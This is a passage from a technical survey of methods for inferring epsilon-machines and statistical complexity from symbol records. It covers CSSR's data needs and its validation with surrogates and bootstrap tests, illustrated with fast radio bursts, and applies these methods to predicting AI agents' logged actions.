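| L | States | h_μ (bits) | C_μ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.792 | 1.459 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 |

The estimate of h_μ falls steadily towards the truth, but C_μ overshoots at L = 2. An analyst can therefore raise L one step at a time and watch whether the results settle. This check is useful but not conclusive, because if a system usually repeats what it did five steps earlier, histories of up to four symbols may show no pattern, and h_μ will stay flat until L reaches 5. Shalizi and colleagues show that L must be large enough for every causal state to contain at least one history of L or fewer symbols. For a periodic sequence, they put this minimum at the length of the period. The size of the record limits how far L can be raised, because long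 histories occur too rarely to test.

Garrone chooses L by formula instead of by hand, using the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC(L) = −2 log(likelihood) + (number of estimated probabilities) × log(number of observations).

The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises with the number of parameters, and the L with the lowest total is chosen. In the Golden Mean example, with one parameter for each history that occurs, the totals are about 3,827 for L = 0, 2,789 for L = 1 and 2,796 for L = 2, so the formula correctly selects L = 1. It is less suited to the Even process because it is meant to find a window that is sufficient by itself, and that process has none. The chosen L will therefore tend to grow with the length of the record, even though CSSR needs only L = 3.

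The significance level α is the probability that the test separates two histories that give the same forecast. Lowering α makes the test more likely to miss small differences between states, while raising it makes the test more likely to create states out of chance fluctuations. Even a low α produces some errors when there are many histories. If CSSR tested all 7,776 histories that six categories allow at L = 5, it would wrongly separate about 78 by chance at α = 0.01. α matters less as the record grows, and Shalizi and colleagues prove that it has no effect on the result in the limit of unlimited data.

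They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, and found that the choice of test made little difference. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026), which applies CSSR to flashes of radio waves from space, uses χ². For an AI system's log, χ² is the more natural choice, because a cumulative distribution requires ordered categories, and categories such as "refusal" and "tool call" have no order.

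### Running time

CSSR reads the record once, counts every block of up to L + 1 symbols, and from then on uses only the table of counts. Its worst-case running time is

O(k^(2L+1)) + O(N),

where k is the number of categories and N the length of the record. Doubling the record therefore only doubles the time for counting, but longer histories can be expensive. With six categories and L = 5, the first term is 6¹¹, or about 363 million.

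In practice CSSR is much faster, because most histories never occur. The number of common histories of length L is roughly 2^(L h_μ), which is 32 if h_μ is 1 bit and L is 5. For logs with a handful of categories, having too few examples of each history is likely to be a problem long before running time is.

### Comparison with more familiar models

Variable-length Markov models also use longer histories only where they help. But each state consists of all histories with one particular ending, so these models need infinitely many states for the Even process. CSSR can put histories with different endings, such as 0 and 011, in the same state.

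Hidden Markov models, which generate symbols from states that the observer can't see, avoid this restriction. The usual way to fit one is to choose a number of states, adjust the probabilities until the model fits the data, and compare models of different sizes on fresh data. Shalizi and Shalizi tested this approach against CSSR in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (2004). They measured how far each model's probabilities for ten-symbol blocks were from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. With 1,000 symbols of the Even process, the average error was 0.19 for CSSR and 1.25 for the hidden Markov models. With 10,000 symbols, the errors were 0.02 and 1.15.

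The comparison favours CSSR partly because the hidden Markov models started with every transition allowed and never reached the right structure. Shalizi and Shalizi expected the gap to be much smaller if a model with the right structure had been among the candidates. An engineer who knows how an agent works may be able to supply such a model.

### Surplus states in short records

CSSR finds the smallest machine when data are unlimited, but Paulson and Griffin (2015) show in *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* that it may not do so from a finite record. Their example is a record of 648 binary symbols, mostly 0s, with L = 2 and α = 0.05. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 0.931 after 00, 0.974 after 10, 1 after 11 and 0.579 after 01.

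The forecast after 10 is statistically compatible with the forecasts after 00 (p = 0.09) and 11 (p = 0.79), although the forecasts after 00 and 11 differ significantly from each other. CSSR groups 10 with 11, the closer match. But a 0 leads from 11 to 10, which is in the same state, and from 10 to 00, which is in another, so the unifilarity step separates 10 and 11 again. The result is four states, one for each history. If CSSR had grouped 10 with 00, no split would have followed, and the machine would have had three states.

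Calculated from the counts in this record, h_μ is about 0.377 bits with the extra fourth state and 0.379 without it, while C_μ is about 0.80 bits with it and 0.49 without it. A surplus state therefore hardly affects an estimate of how predictable a system is, but it can seriously distort an estimate of how much memory the prediction needs.

Paulson and Griffin propose searching for the smallest unifilar machine whose states contain only statistically compatible histories. This can remove more states as the alphabet grows. In their worst case for L = 2 and six categories, CSSR returns 36 states where 24 are enough. But they prove that the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their direct formulation took about 100 seconds on a record of ten binary symbols. A faster one, which finds groups of mutually compatible histories, took less than 0.2 seconds on binary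 records of up to 10,000 symbols, but up to two minutes on records of 100 symbols with three categories.

This search is worth considering for AI logs when the alphabet is small and C_μ itself is of interest. The smallest compatible machine may not be the true one, however. With more data, the difference between 00 and 10 might have become significant, in which case the fourth state would have been real.

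### Comparing listed machines

CSSR returns one machine and does not show how well the alternatives fit the record. In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013) instead start with a list of candidate machines and calculate the probability of each one given the record.

Unifilarity makes this practical. Once we assume a candidate and a starting state, the record can follow only one path through the machine. If the path needs a transition that the machine doesn't have, the record rules out that combination. Otherwise, we count how often each state emits each symbol, and average the probability of the record over all possible values of the machine's transition probabilities. For a state that emits n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, and with all values equally likely beforehand, this average is

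n₀! n₁! / (n₀ + n₁ + 1)!.

Suppose a record of 12 symbols from the Golden Mean process has four 0s and eight 1s, and we know that it starts in state A. State B always emits a 1 and accounts for four of the 1s, so A emits four 0s and four 1s. The formula gives a probability of 1/630 for the Golden Mean machine and 1/6,435 for a one-state machine, which treats all 12 symbols as tosses of a biased coin. The record is therefore about ten times as probable under the Golden Mean machine.

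Strelioff and Crutchfield also give larger machines a lower prior probability. In most of their tests, each extra state lowers it by a factor of about 55, so the one-state machine would still be more probable in this example. With 24 symbols in the same proportions, the record would be 84 times as probable under the Golden Mean machine as under the one-state machine, which is enough to outweigh the penalty. The choice of penalty can affect the result for short records, and they advise testing other values.

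The method was tested on simulated records, with a list of all 36,660 binary machines of a certain type with up to five states as candidates. After 32 symbols of the Golden Mean process, the one-state machine was still the most probable. The correct machine had a probability of 78.7% after 64 symbols and 99.7% after 128. The method also gives ranges for h_μ and C_μ. After 64 symbols, the 95% range was 0.52 to 0.69 bits for h_μ and 0.82 to 1.80 bits for C_μ, so the estimate of predictability was much more precise than the estimate of memory.

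The same pattern appeared with a process that has infinitely many causal states, so no machine on the list could be right. The estimate of h_μ still converged on the true value, but the estimate of C_μ did not settle, because several five-state machines were almost equally probable.

The type of machine on the list is a serious limitation for AI logs. Every machine on the list with more than one state forbids some sequence of symbols, so if every sequence eventually occurs, only the one-state machine remains. Consider a system with two possible outputs that repeats its last output with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Its true h_μ is 0.469 bits and its C_μ is 1 bit. Every sequence is possible, so a long record would leave only the one-state machine, with an h_μ of 1 bit and a C_μ of 0. Deployed systems make occasional errors and seldom rule out any sequence of categories, so this problem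 is likely to be common.

The calculation works with any list of unifilar machines, and a short list avoids the problem if it includes machines that allow all sequences. For example, an engineer could compare a machine without memory, one that remembers whether the last tool call failed, and one that counts consecutive failures. In *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines*, Brodu and Crutchfield (2021) call Bayesian inference the most reliable estimation method and say it works well on small data sets, though Crutchfield helped to develop it. Bayesian inference is the best choice for a short log when someone can name the plausible structures in advance.

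Computing time limits how many candidate machines can be listed. Evaluating 36,660 candidates against a record of 131,072 symbols took between 0.6 and 1.6 hours with unoptimised code on a single processor thread. There are about two billion binary machines of this type with up to eight states, and larger alphabets allow many more.

### Records of continuous measurements

Response times, answer lengths and classifier scores are numbers, and sorting them into categories discards detail. Brodu and Crutchfield developed a version of the epsilon-machine that doesn't need categories. Jurgens and Brodu (2024), in *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines*, describe how to estimate its states in four steps:

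1. Choose a length for pasts and a length for futures, and cut the record into pairs of a past and the future that followed it.
2. Choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two sequences are, for the pasts and another for the futures.
3. For a given past, give every past in the record a weight based on its similarity to that one.
4. Combine the futures that followed those pasts, using the same weights. The result is an estimate of the probabilities for the future.

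Each past thus becomes a point in a space of forecasts, where pasts with similar forecasts are close together. A further calculation reduces this space to a few coordinates, ordered by how much each helps distinguish forecasts.

The method can combine numerical and symbolic data. Jurgens and Brodu applied it to 4,018 days of measurements from a French crop field, including temperature, rainfall and carbon dioxide flux. They used three months of data to forecast the next three. The first two coordinates followed the seasons, and later ones separated years with different crop patterns. For an AI agent, the data might include the category of each action, its duration and its cost.

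The analyst has to choose the kernels, the scale on which two values count as similar, and how much weight to give distant events. These choices determine which differences the method can detect. The method also compares every past with every other, so a record of 100,000 steps requires about ten billion comparisons. The result is a cloud of points instead of a list of states, so the simple sum that gives C_μ has no direct equivalent. Jurgens and Brodu left the transitions between states for later work, although Brodu and Crutchfield had already proposed a way to estimate them. For logs that consist of tool calls and refusals, CSSR is simpler and gives h_μ directly. Kernels are more useful when the timing or size of an output carries much of the information.

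### Applying the methods to a system with inputs

All the methods above describe a single stream. Shalizi and Shalizi believed that CSSR could be adapted to systems with inputs. An analyst can also use the ordinary version by treating each input and the output that follows it as one combined symbol. The result is a joint machine for the system and its users. For each state i, we can then calculate

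H[input, output | i] − H[input | i]

and average the results over the states with weights π_i. This gives the system's conditional entropy rate.

The drawback of combining prompts and outputs into single symbols is a larger alphabet. Four categories of prompt and six of output make 24 combined symbols, with 576 possible histories of length 2 and 13,824 of length 3.

Session boundaries are easier to handle. CSSR needs only counts, so the analyst can count histories within each session and add up the totals, so that no history spans two sessions. The kernel method also accepts a record in separate blocks.

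### Software

The algorithm's home page, *CSSR*, offers the original source code and documentation under the GNU Public License. A newer Python package, emic, includes CSSR, Bayesian Structural Inference and three other methods, and calculates h_μ, C_μ and excess entropy from the results. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, has a short example that generates 10,000 symbols of the Golden Mean process and runs CSSR on them. The example forbids consecutive 1s instead of consecutive 0s, but this doesn't affect the measures. Running it is a quick way to check an installation, since h_μ should be close to 0.667 bits per symbol and C_μ close to 0.918 bits. Inria, the French computing research institute, offers Jurgens and Brodu's code for kernel epsilon-machines under the MIT licence.

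## How much data the estimate needs and how to test it

CSSR returns a machine from any record, even one far too short to support it. The analyst therefore has to work out how much history the record can support, then test whether the machine reflects the system or only chance.

### Two errors that pull C_μ in opposite directions

Sampling noise raises the estimate of C_μ because it makes histories with the same forecast look different. Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times and treat each of the 32 possible histories of length 5 as a separate state. The true C_μ is 0, but this machine has a C_μ of about 5 bits. Each history occurs about 31 times, and the share of heads after it differs from one half by chance, so the next toss looks slightly more predictable than it is. An entropy estimated from n tosses is too low by about 1/(2n ln 2) bits on average. Here n is about 31 for each state,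 so the machine's h_μ is about 0.023 bits too low, or 0.977 bits instead of 1. CSSR does much better because it splits states only when a test finds a significant difference, but its false splits also raise C_μ and lower h_μ, as the surplus state in Paulson and Griffin's example did.

Setting L too short usually lowers the estimated C_μ, because it merges histories that give different forecasts. Suppose a system with two possible outputs repeats what it did five steps earlier with probability 0.9. The best forecast needs the last five symbols, so C_μ is 5 bits, and h_μ is 0.469 bits. With L = 4, the record looks like flips of a fair coin, so the estimated C_μ is 0 and the estimated h_μ is 1 bit.

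A short L can also make the estimate of C_μ too high. For the Even process, L = 2 gives 1.459 bits instead of 0.918. Shalizi and colleagues explain that when CSSR starts from the wrong states, the step that makes the machine unifilar can split them into more states than the true machine has. An estimate of C_μ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Errors in h_μ are easier to interpret, because false splits make a system look more predictable than it is and missing history makes it look less predictable.

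### How long a history a log can support

CSSR's test compares how often each symbol follows each history. With k categories there are k^L histories of length L, and any of k symbols can follow each one, so the table of counts has k^(L+1) cells. A log of N steps puts on average

N / k^(L+1)

observations in each cell. The χ² test is reliable only if the expected count in each cell is at least a few.

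Suppose an agent's log has 25 categories of action and 100,000 steps. At L = 2, the 15,625 cells have an average of 6.4 observations each, which is just enough. At L = 3, the average is 0.26, and it would take about two million steps to bring it to 5. Merging categories allows longer histories, as the table shows for the same 100,000 steps.

| Categories | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
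| 25 | 160 | 6.4 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 2,778 | 463 | 77 | 13 | 2.1 |

These are averages, and real logs are uneven. Suppose five of the 25 categories each account for 18% of the steps and the other twenty for 0.5% each. If the steps were independent, a given sequence of three common actions would occur about 583 times in the log, while one of three rare actions would have roughly a 1 in 80 chance of occurring. The rare actions may be the ones an overseer cares about most, such as deletions or refusals, and the log contains the least evidence about what follows them.

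A count of 6.4 per cell also gives only a loose guarantee of accuracy. If a history occurs n times, the chance that the estimated probability of a given next symbol is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). At L = 2, each history in the agent's log occurs 160 times on average. For a history with that many occurrences, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.11 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. At L = 1, the margin is 0.02.

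If we require at least c observations per cell, the formula for the average count gives

L ≤ log(N/c) / log k − 1.

The usable history length L therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the record. With 25 categories, each extra symbol of history requires 25 times as much data.

This limit is pessimistic for a predictable system, which produces only a small fraction of the possible sequences. About 2^(h_μ(L+1)) blocks of length L + 1 are common. Haslinger, Klinkner and Shalizi (2009), in *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains*, which applies CSSR to the firing of neurons, accordingly give the limit as

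L ≤ log₂ N / h_μ − 1.

It comes from a theorem by Katalin Marton and Paul Shields, who proved that estimates of block probabilities do not converge if the blocks grow any faster than this. If the agent's h_μ is 2 bits, the limit for 100,000 steps is L = 7 instead of 2. But at this limit each common block occurs only about once, so a sensible L is smaller. The formula also requires h_μ, which is unknown. Haslinger and colleagues suggest using log₂ k instead, or the h_μ that CSSR finds with L = 1. Both tend to be too high, which makes the calculated L smaller.

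Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, used CSSR to compare brain recordings from awake and anaesthetised fruit flies. They explain that, beyond the limit, the estimated forecast for a rarely seen history almost never matches that of an existing state, so CSSR creates a new state for nearly every string.

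Reconstructing even a simple machine can require a fairly long record. In simulations by Shalizi and colleagues with α = 0.001, CSSR never found the correct two-state machine for the Even process from 100 symbols, and found it only occasionally from 1,000. Once the states are correct, the forecast error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

### What exact statistics would settle

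More data can help only if different machines eventually produce different statistics. Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, proves how long a block of symbols must be to tell two finite machines apart, if we know the exact probability of every block of that length.

For each state of a machine, find the shortest string of symbols after which the machine is certain to be in that state. Let a be the length of the longest of these strings for one machine, and b the same length for the other. Then, for each pair of states within a machine, find the shortest string to which the two states give different probabilities, and let d be the length of the longest of these in either machine. If the two machines give the same probability to every block of length

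a + b + d + 1,

they are the same machine, apart from the names of the states.

In the Even process, a 0 shows that the machine is in state A and the string 01 shows that it is in state B, so a is 2. The two states differ in the probability that the next symbol is 0, so d is 1. Blocks of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 symbols therefore distinguish this machine from any other with the same a and d. An older bound, r + s − 1 for machines with r and s states, is only 3 for two machines with two states each. The new bound is lower for machines that have many states but a short memory. If the states of a binary machine are the last m symbols, and each gives a different forecast, the new bound is 2m + 2 and the old one is 2^(m+1) − 1. For m = 5, these are 12 and 63.

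Neither bound gives the number of symbols to record. If an agent's actions fall into 25 categories and forecasts of its behavior depend on its last two actions, the new bound requires the exact probabilities of blocks of length 6. There are about 244 million such blocks, and a log of 100,000 steps contains fewer than one in a thousand of them. Two machines may also differ too slightly for any realistic log to distinguish them. Wieczyński notes that "identifiability alone does not control sampling error" and leaves finite-sample guarantees to future work.

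The new bound also doesn't cover machines whose state an observer can't identify with certainty from any finite string of outputs. Suppose a system alternates between two modes and can answer or refuse in both, but refuses more often in one of them. An observer with a long record can be almost sure which mode the system is in, but never certain. CSSR's proof of convergence doesn't cover such systems either.

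### Comparing the estimate with shuffled data

A study of fast radio bursts is a good example of how to test a reconstruction. These bursts are millisecond flashes of radio waves, mostly from other galaxies, and some sources produce them repeatedly. In *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, Tom Kimpson and Joseph O'Leary asked whether the waiting time between two bursts depends on earlier waiting times. They had 1,613, 877 and 193 waiting times from three sources. They sorted these from shortest to longest into k equally full categories, with k from 2 to 5, and ran CSSR on the resulting symbols with L = 5 and α = 0.001.

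These records are too short for the χ² test at most of these settings. There are between 3 and 25 observations per cell with k = 2, but fewer than 0.4 with k = 4. Kimpson and O'Leary therefore compared the real data with surrogates rather than relying on the test's nominal error rate. For each source and each k, they made 1,000 surrogates by shuffling the waiting times at random, and ran each one through the same procedure as the real data. Shuffling preserves how often each symbol occurs but destroys any dependence on the past. The p-value is the share of surrogates whose C_μ is at least as high as that of the real data.

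| Source | Waiting times | C_μ, k = 2 | C_μ, k = 3 | C_μ, k = 4 | C_μ, k = 5 | p-value, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRB 20121102A | 1,613 | 0.918 | 0 | 1.116 | 0.831 | 0.005 |
| FRB 20201124A | 877 | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| FRB 20220912A | 193 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

(The last p-value is below 1 because the unrounded C_μ is very slightly above 0.)

At k = 4 the surrogates for the first two sources had a mean C_μ of about 0.1 bits, well below the real values of about 1 bit. Most surrogates gave a value near 0, but a smaller group gave 0.7 to 0.8 bits, because CSSR either leaves the first state whole or splits it. A C_μ of 0.8 bits can therefore come from data with no memory, and only the comparison with surrogates shows how often that happens.

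The evidence for memory is good but not overwhelming. Testing four alphabets raises the probability that at least one produces a low p-value by chance. Correcting for this gives p-values of 0.020 and 0.028 at k = 4. Correcting for all twelve combinations of source and alphabet raises both to 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The memory also barely improves prediction. For both sources, h_μ is 1.97 bits out of a possible 2, so knowing the past removes only about 1.5% of the uncertainty about the next symbol. An AI system's log could likewise have a C_μ clearly above that of the surrogates while the system's outputs remain almost impossible to forecast.

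The zeros in the table have two different explanations. For the first two sources, the zeros at k = 2 and k = 3 are false. Kimpson and O'Leary found this out by measuring the mutual information between neighbouring symbols,

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the share of neighbouring pairs in which a comes first and b second. It was significantly higher than in shuffled copies at every k, so the symbols did contain memory, and CSSR had missed it because the coarse categories made the forecasts too similar. For the third source it was not significant at any k.

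This check takes little enough computation to run on any log, but it detects only dependence between neighbouring symbols. In the earlier process that produces two fair tosses and then a symbol recording whether they matched, neighbours are independent, so their mutual information is 0 even though a third of the symbols are fully predictable.

Kimpson and O'Leary also measured how often their procedure errs, using simulated sequences of 100 to 2,000 waiting times. It wrongly detected memory in at most 8% of sequences without any, against a target of 5%. For a source that switches between two burst rates, with k = 4 and at least 200 waiting times, it detected the memory in 64% to 80% of cases. Because the procedure misses real memory fairly often, the result for the third source, with 193 waiting times, is inconclusive.

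Shuffling tests only whether there is any memory. To test whether the memory goes beyond a particular simple kind, the analyst can generate surrogates from a model with only that kind. Kimpson and O'Leary fitted a two-rate switching model to each source and simulated it 1,000 times. Only 14 simulations for the first source and 6 for the second reached the observed C_μ. For an agent's log, the natural equivalent is a model in which each action depends only on the one before.

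Logs that include inputs need a different shuffle, because a full shuffle also destroys patterns in the prompts. If the prompts come from a fixed list, the analyst can shuffle outputs only among steps with the same category of prompt. This keeps the order of the prompts and the usual response to each, and removes only the past's influence on the system. This method does not work for conversations, where later prompts depend on earlier outputs.

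### Intervals that respect dependence

A surrogate test shows whether C_μ is above what chance produces, but not how precise the estimate is. Analysts usually measure precision with a bootstrap. They draw new records at random from the original, repeat the analysis on each, and look at the spread of the results. Drawing single symbols would destroy the memory that C_μ is meant to measure. Kimpson and O'Leary instead drew blocks of consecutive waiting times and joined them until each new record was as long as the original. Their blocks had 12, 10 and 6 waiting times for the three sources, roughly the cube root of each record's length.

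With 200 such records per source, the 95% intervals for C_μ at k = 4 were 0 to 1.62 bits, 0 to 1.66 bits and 0 to 1.42 bits. The intervals included 0 for every source at every k, even where the surrogate test found memory, again because CSSR either splits or doesn't, so some of the new records gave 0 and others about 1 bit. Kimpson and O'Leary argue that this reflects how imprecisely they know the value of C_μ and does not undermine the evidence for memory. That is reasonable, since their simulated sources with known memory also sometimes gave 0. But with estimates this imprecise, the difference between 1.116 and 0.986 bits doesn't support much of a conclusion.

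The blocks may also have been too short. Later controls traced the memory to differences between observing sessions, and resampling in blocks of 6 to 12 waiting times scrambles any pattern longer than a block. Kimpson and O'Leary suggest resampling whole sessions instead. This also suits AI agents, because their logs usually divide naturally into many sessions. The same resampled logs give an interval for h_μ, which matters more for predictability and will usually be much narrower.

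### Changing the alphabet, L and α

An estimate that depends heavily on the analyst's settings is weak evidence about the system. In the burst data, varying α from 0.0001 to 0.01 made no difference. Haslinger and colleagues found little effect between 0.001 and 0.1, and Muñoz and colleagues found none between 0.001 and 0.01.

L mattered more. The result for FRB 20201124A was stable from L = 4, but CSSR detected the memory in FRB 20121102A only at L = 5, the longest history Kimpson and O'Leary tried. Nobody knows whether C_μ for FRB 20121102A would change again at L = 6.

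The choice of categories affected the results most. When Kimpson and O'Leary replaced categories containing equal numbers of waiting times with categories of equal width, C_μ fell to 0 for all three sources, because most waiting times landed in one category. With categories of equal width on a logarithmic scale, C_μ was 1.014 bits for FRB 20121102A and 0 for the other two. The result for FRB 20201124A therefore depends on one way of sorting the data. An analyst of AI outputs should likewise repeat the reconstruction with a second, equally defensible set of categories.

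An analyst could also pick the settings that give the most impressive result. Kimpson and O'Leary guarded against this by using simulated data to choose k = 4 as their main setting. In the simulations, k = 4 gave values of C_μ close to the expected one, while k = 5 overestimated C_μ for the longest sequences.

Another useful test is to delete a few observations at random. When Kimpson and O'Leary removed 72 of the 1,652 bursts from FRB 20121102A, C_μ stayed above 0.5 bits in only 20% of trials. When they removed 58 of the 881 bursts from FRB 20201124A, it stayed above 0.5 bits in 78%. The result was more fragile for the source with more data, and a reader would not expect this from the length of its record or its p-value.

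### Log loss on data the machine has not seen

The most direct test of a machine is to forecast with it. The analyst reconstructs the machine from the earlier part of the log, then runs it unchanged through the later part. The log loss is the average of the penalty defined above, −log₂ p, over the symbols in the later part.

Both kinds of error raise the log loss on new data. A machine that merges different histories forecasts badly on any data, while one with false splits looks good on the data used to build it but does worse on new data. In the coin example, the machine with 32 states has an apparent h_μ of 0.977 bits, but its log loss on new tosses is about 1.023 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from always giving heads a probability of one half. A gap between the apparent h_μ and the log loss on new data is therefore a sign of too many states.

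If the system does not change, the reconstructed machine's log loss on new data is on average at least as high as the true h_μ. It therefore doesn't overstate predictability on average, which makes it more useful to report than the h_μ calculated from the machine itself. It needs baselines for comparison, such as the log loss of a forecaster that uses only the symbol frequencies and of one that also uses the last symbol. If the machine's log loss isn't lower than the second forecaster's, its additional states haven't been shown to help predict the next output.

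Agents' logs should be split into training and test data at the boundaries between sessions, so that no session is used both to build the machine and to test it. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the machine from giving any symbol a probability of exactly 0, which would make the penalty infinite if that symbol appeared.

Log loss measures only the forecast of the next symbol. Haslinger and colleagues also tested whether their machines reproduced longer patterns. They simulated each machine 10,000 times and checked whether the gaps between a neuron's spikes fell within the range of the simulated gaps. CSSR does not use the distribution of gaps to build the machine, so this is a largely separate test. For an AI agent, the analyst could make the same comparison using the number of steps between errors or between requests for human help.

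### Can anyone infer C_μ from data?

In his 2017 *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"*, Grassberger called inferring C_μ from measured data "very difficult and so far unsolved". His longer paper lists five ways in which a finite record misleads:

- A rare sequence has not yet appeared and looks impossible.
- An impossible sequence appears because of a recording error.
- Two different forecasts look the same.
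- Two identical forecasts look different.
- A long sequence is impossible, but the record is too short to show it.

Most statistical estimates have similar problems, but Grassberger points out that C_μ is worse because it can jump. An arbitrarily small error in the forecasts can change C_μ by a whole bit while barely changing h_μ. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and repeats its last one with probability 0.51. The forecast depends on the last action, so there are two causal states and C_μ is 1 bit. If the probability were exactly 0.5, there would be one state and C_μ would be 0, but h_μ would rise only from 0.9997 bits to 1 bit. A test at α = 0.01 would need about 17,000 steps to have an even chance of detecting the difference between the two probabilities.

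Shalizi and colleagues published a proof in 2002 that seems to answer this. They assume that the process is stationary and has finitely many causal states, and that L is long enough for every state to contain a history of at most L symbols. They conclude that the probability of CSSR finding the wrong states then goes to 0 as the record grows.

The proof's argument against false splits, the error that Grassberger stresses, has a weak point. It relies on the claim that the estimated forecasts for two equivalent histories eventually become too close for the test to separate, which doesn't hold for a test with a fixed α. Such a test becomes stricter as the counts grow, at the same rate as the sampling error shrinks, so it goes on separating equivalent histories in a fraction α of comparisons, however long the record is. Grassberger makes the same point when he says that better data would still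 leave a finite chance of the wrong inference.

Lowering α as the record grows fixes this. The Bayesian Information Criterion, for example, does so in effect. Its penalty for one extra parameter corresponds to an α of about 0.0007 for 100,000 symbols and 0.0002 for a million. The conclusion is then sound in the long run, though it still isn't guaranteed for any particular log.

Crutchfield replied in October 2017 that newer methods, including Bayesian structural inference, had made the issues "moot". Bayesian structural inference does make the jump less abrupt, because it gives some probability to both one state and two when the record doesn't clearly favor either. But it works only if the analyst's candidates include the right machine. In the earlier test where none of the candidates was right, only the estimate of h_μ settled.

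Grassberger's objection therefore still applies to C_μ when nobody knows the form of the machine in advance, as is usual with a deployed AI system. It is much weaker against h_μ. Grassberger avoided inference in his own early work because of these five problems, but in 2017 he called that a mistake, since an inferred machine can be a useful conjecture for others to test.

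## What automata fitted to AI agents' logs have shown

Nobody appears to have reconstructed an epsilon-machine from a language model's outputs, in deployment or in a laboratory. The "agents" from which Garrone reconstructed machines were simulated people in an agent-based model, not AI systems.

Other researchers have estimated something close to h_μ for generated text. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the entropy rate per word, assuming a stationary source. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found that lossless compression usually shrinks text from language models more than text written by people. Neither approach produces states, and both describe wording, while an overseer usually cares more about actions. The nearest evidence about actions comes from simpler state machines fitted to AI agents' logs.

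### Machines that remember only the last activity

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, fitted machines to twelve public datasets of between 184 and 8,337 runs each. The tasks include coding, web browsing, customer service and operating a desktop computer. They sorted every message in a run into an activity, usually the name of the tool called, which gave alphabets of 6 to 42 activities. They then built each machine in three steps:

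1. Arrange the runs in a tree, with a separate state for each distinct beginning of a run.
2. Merge all states that the same activity leads to.
3. Delete any transition that occurs only once in the whole dataset, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Suppose a run consists of a user's message, a search, an edit, another search and a command. The tree has separate states for the two searches. Step 2 merges them, creating a loop from search to edit and back.

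The machines have 7 to 43 states, always one for each activity plus a starting state. The number of states therefore comes from the choice of categories and does not measure how complicated the agents are. An agent that picked among 42 activities at random would also produce a machine with 43 states.

The forecasts are more informative. The table gives the log loss, in bits per activity, on runs not used for fitting. The last column is for a logistic regression that uses the last seven activities and the machine's current state.

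| Dataset | Activities | All equally likely | Frequencies alone | Last activity | Last seven activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 9 | 3.17 | 2.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 24 | 4.59 | 2.85 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Who_and_When (teams of agents) | 8 | 3.00 | 2.23 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| ATBench (safety tests) | 14 | 3.81 | 2.80 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Average, with Mind2Web | | | 2.44 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

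Mind2Web, the fifth dataset in the averages, contains reference demonstrations of web tasks instead of an agent's own attempts.

Compared with knowing only how often each activity occurs, knowing the last activity reduces uncertainty about the next one by 62%. The logs are therefore fairly predictable at this level of detail. But the machine adds little, because its forecasts match those of a simple table of which activity follows which to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets.

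Some of the reported hit rates are less convincing. On SWE-smith, the machine's most likely next activity is reportedly right 100% of the time, yet its log loss is 0.64 bits. A forecaster that was always right would soon give its first choice a probability near 1, so its log loss would be near 0. A neural network tested on the same number of steps was right 86% of the time, which is more plausible.

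### Why these are not epsilon-machines

An epsilon-machine merges histories that give the same forecasts, whereas Cho and colleagues merge histories that end in the same activity. Their rule can produce too many states or too few. For a fair coin, it gives heads and tails separate states, although the forecast is the same after both. For the Even process, it puts all histories that end in 1 into one state, although the forecast depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* calls the machine "provably minimal", but it is not minimal in the epsilon-machine sense, because activities with identical forecasts keep separate states.

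The log losses show that the last activity is not always enough. If it were, earlier activities would not improve the forecast, yet they lower the average log loss by 0.2 bits. The improvement is 0.39 bits on SWE-agent and only 0.08 on ATBench. Some of it may reflect the difference between logistic regression and simple counting, but direct estimates of entropy also point to longer memory. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity is 1.06 bits given the last activity, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. On SWE-smith, the values are 0.63, 0.55 and 0.55. (On Mind2Web they are 0.74, 0.79 and 0.68. More history can't raise the true entropy, so the estimates for that dataset are off by at least a few hundredths of a bit.)

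On SWE-agent, keeping the last two activities works better than keeping only one, probably because the last one often doesn't show which command the agent ran. About half of the entries in these logs are replies from the agent's environment, and they all have the same category.

The memory may extend much further. Cho and colleagues also trained a neural network that could use up to 50 past activities. Its log loss on SWE-agent was 0.51 bits, compared with 0.69 bits for the regression that used seven. The comparison is only approximate because they tested the network on a single split of the data and the regression on 25 splits.

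An agent's memory may extend beyond one activity. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite control program with a random component, such as a language model, and explicit memory. If the memory is a buffer of limited size, it has finitely many possible contents, so a finite machine can describe the agent, though that machine could have far more than 43 states.

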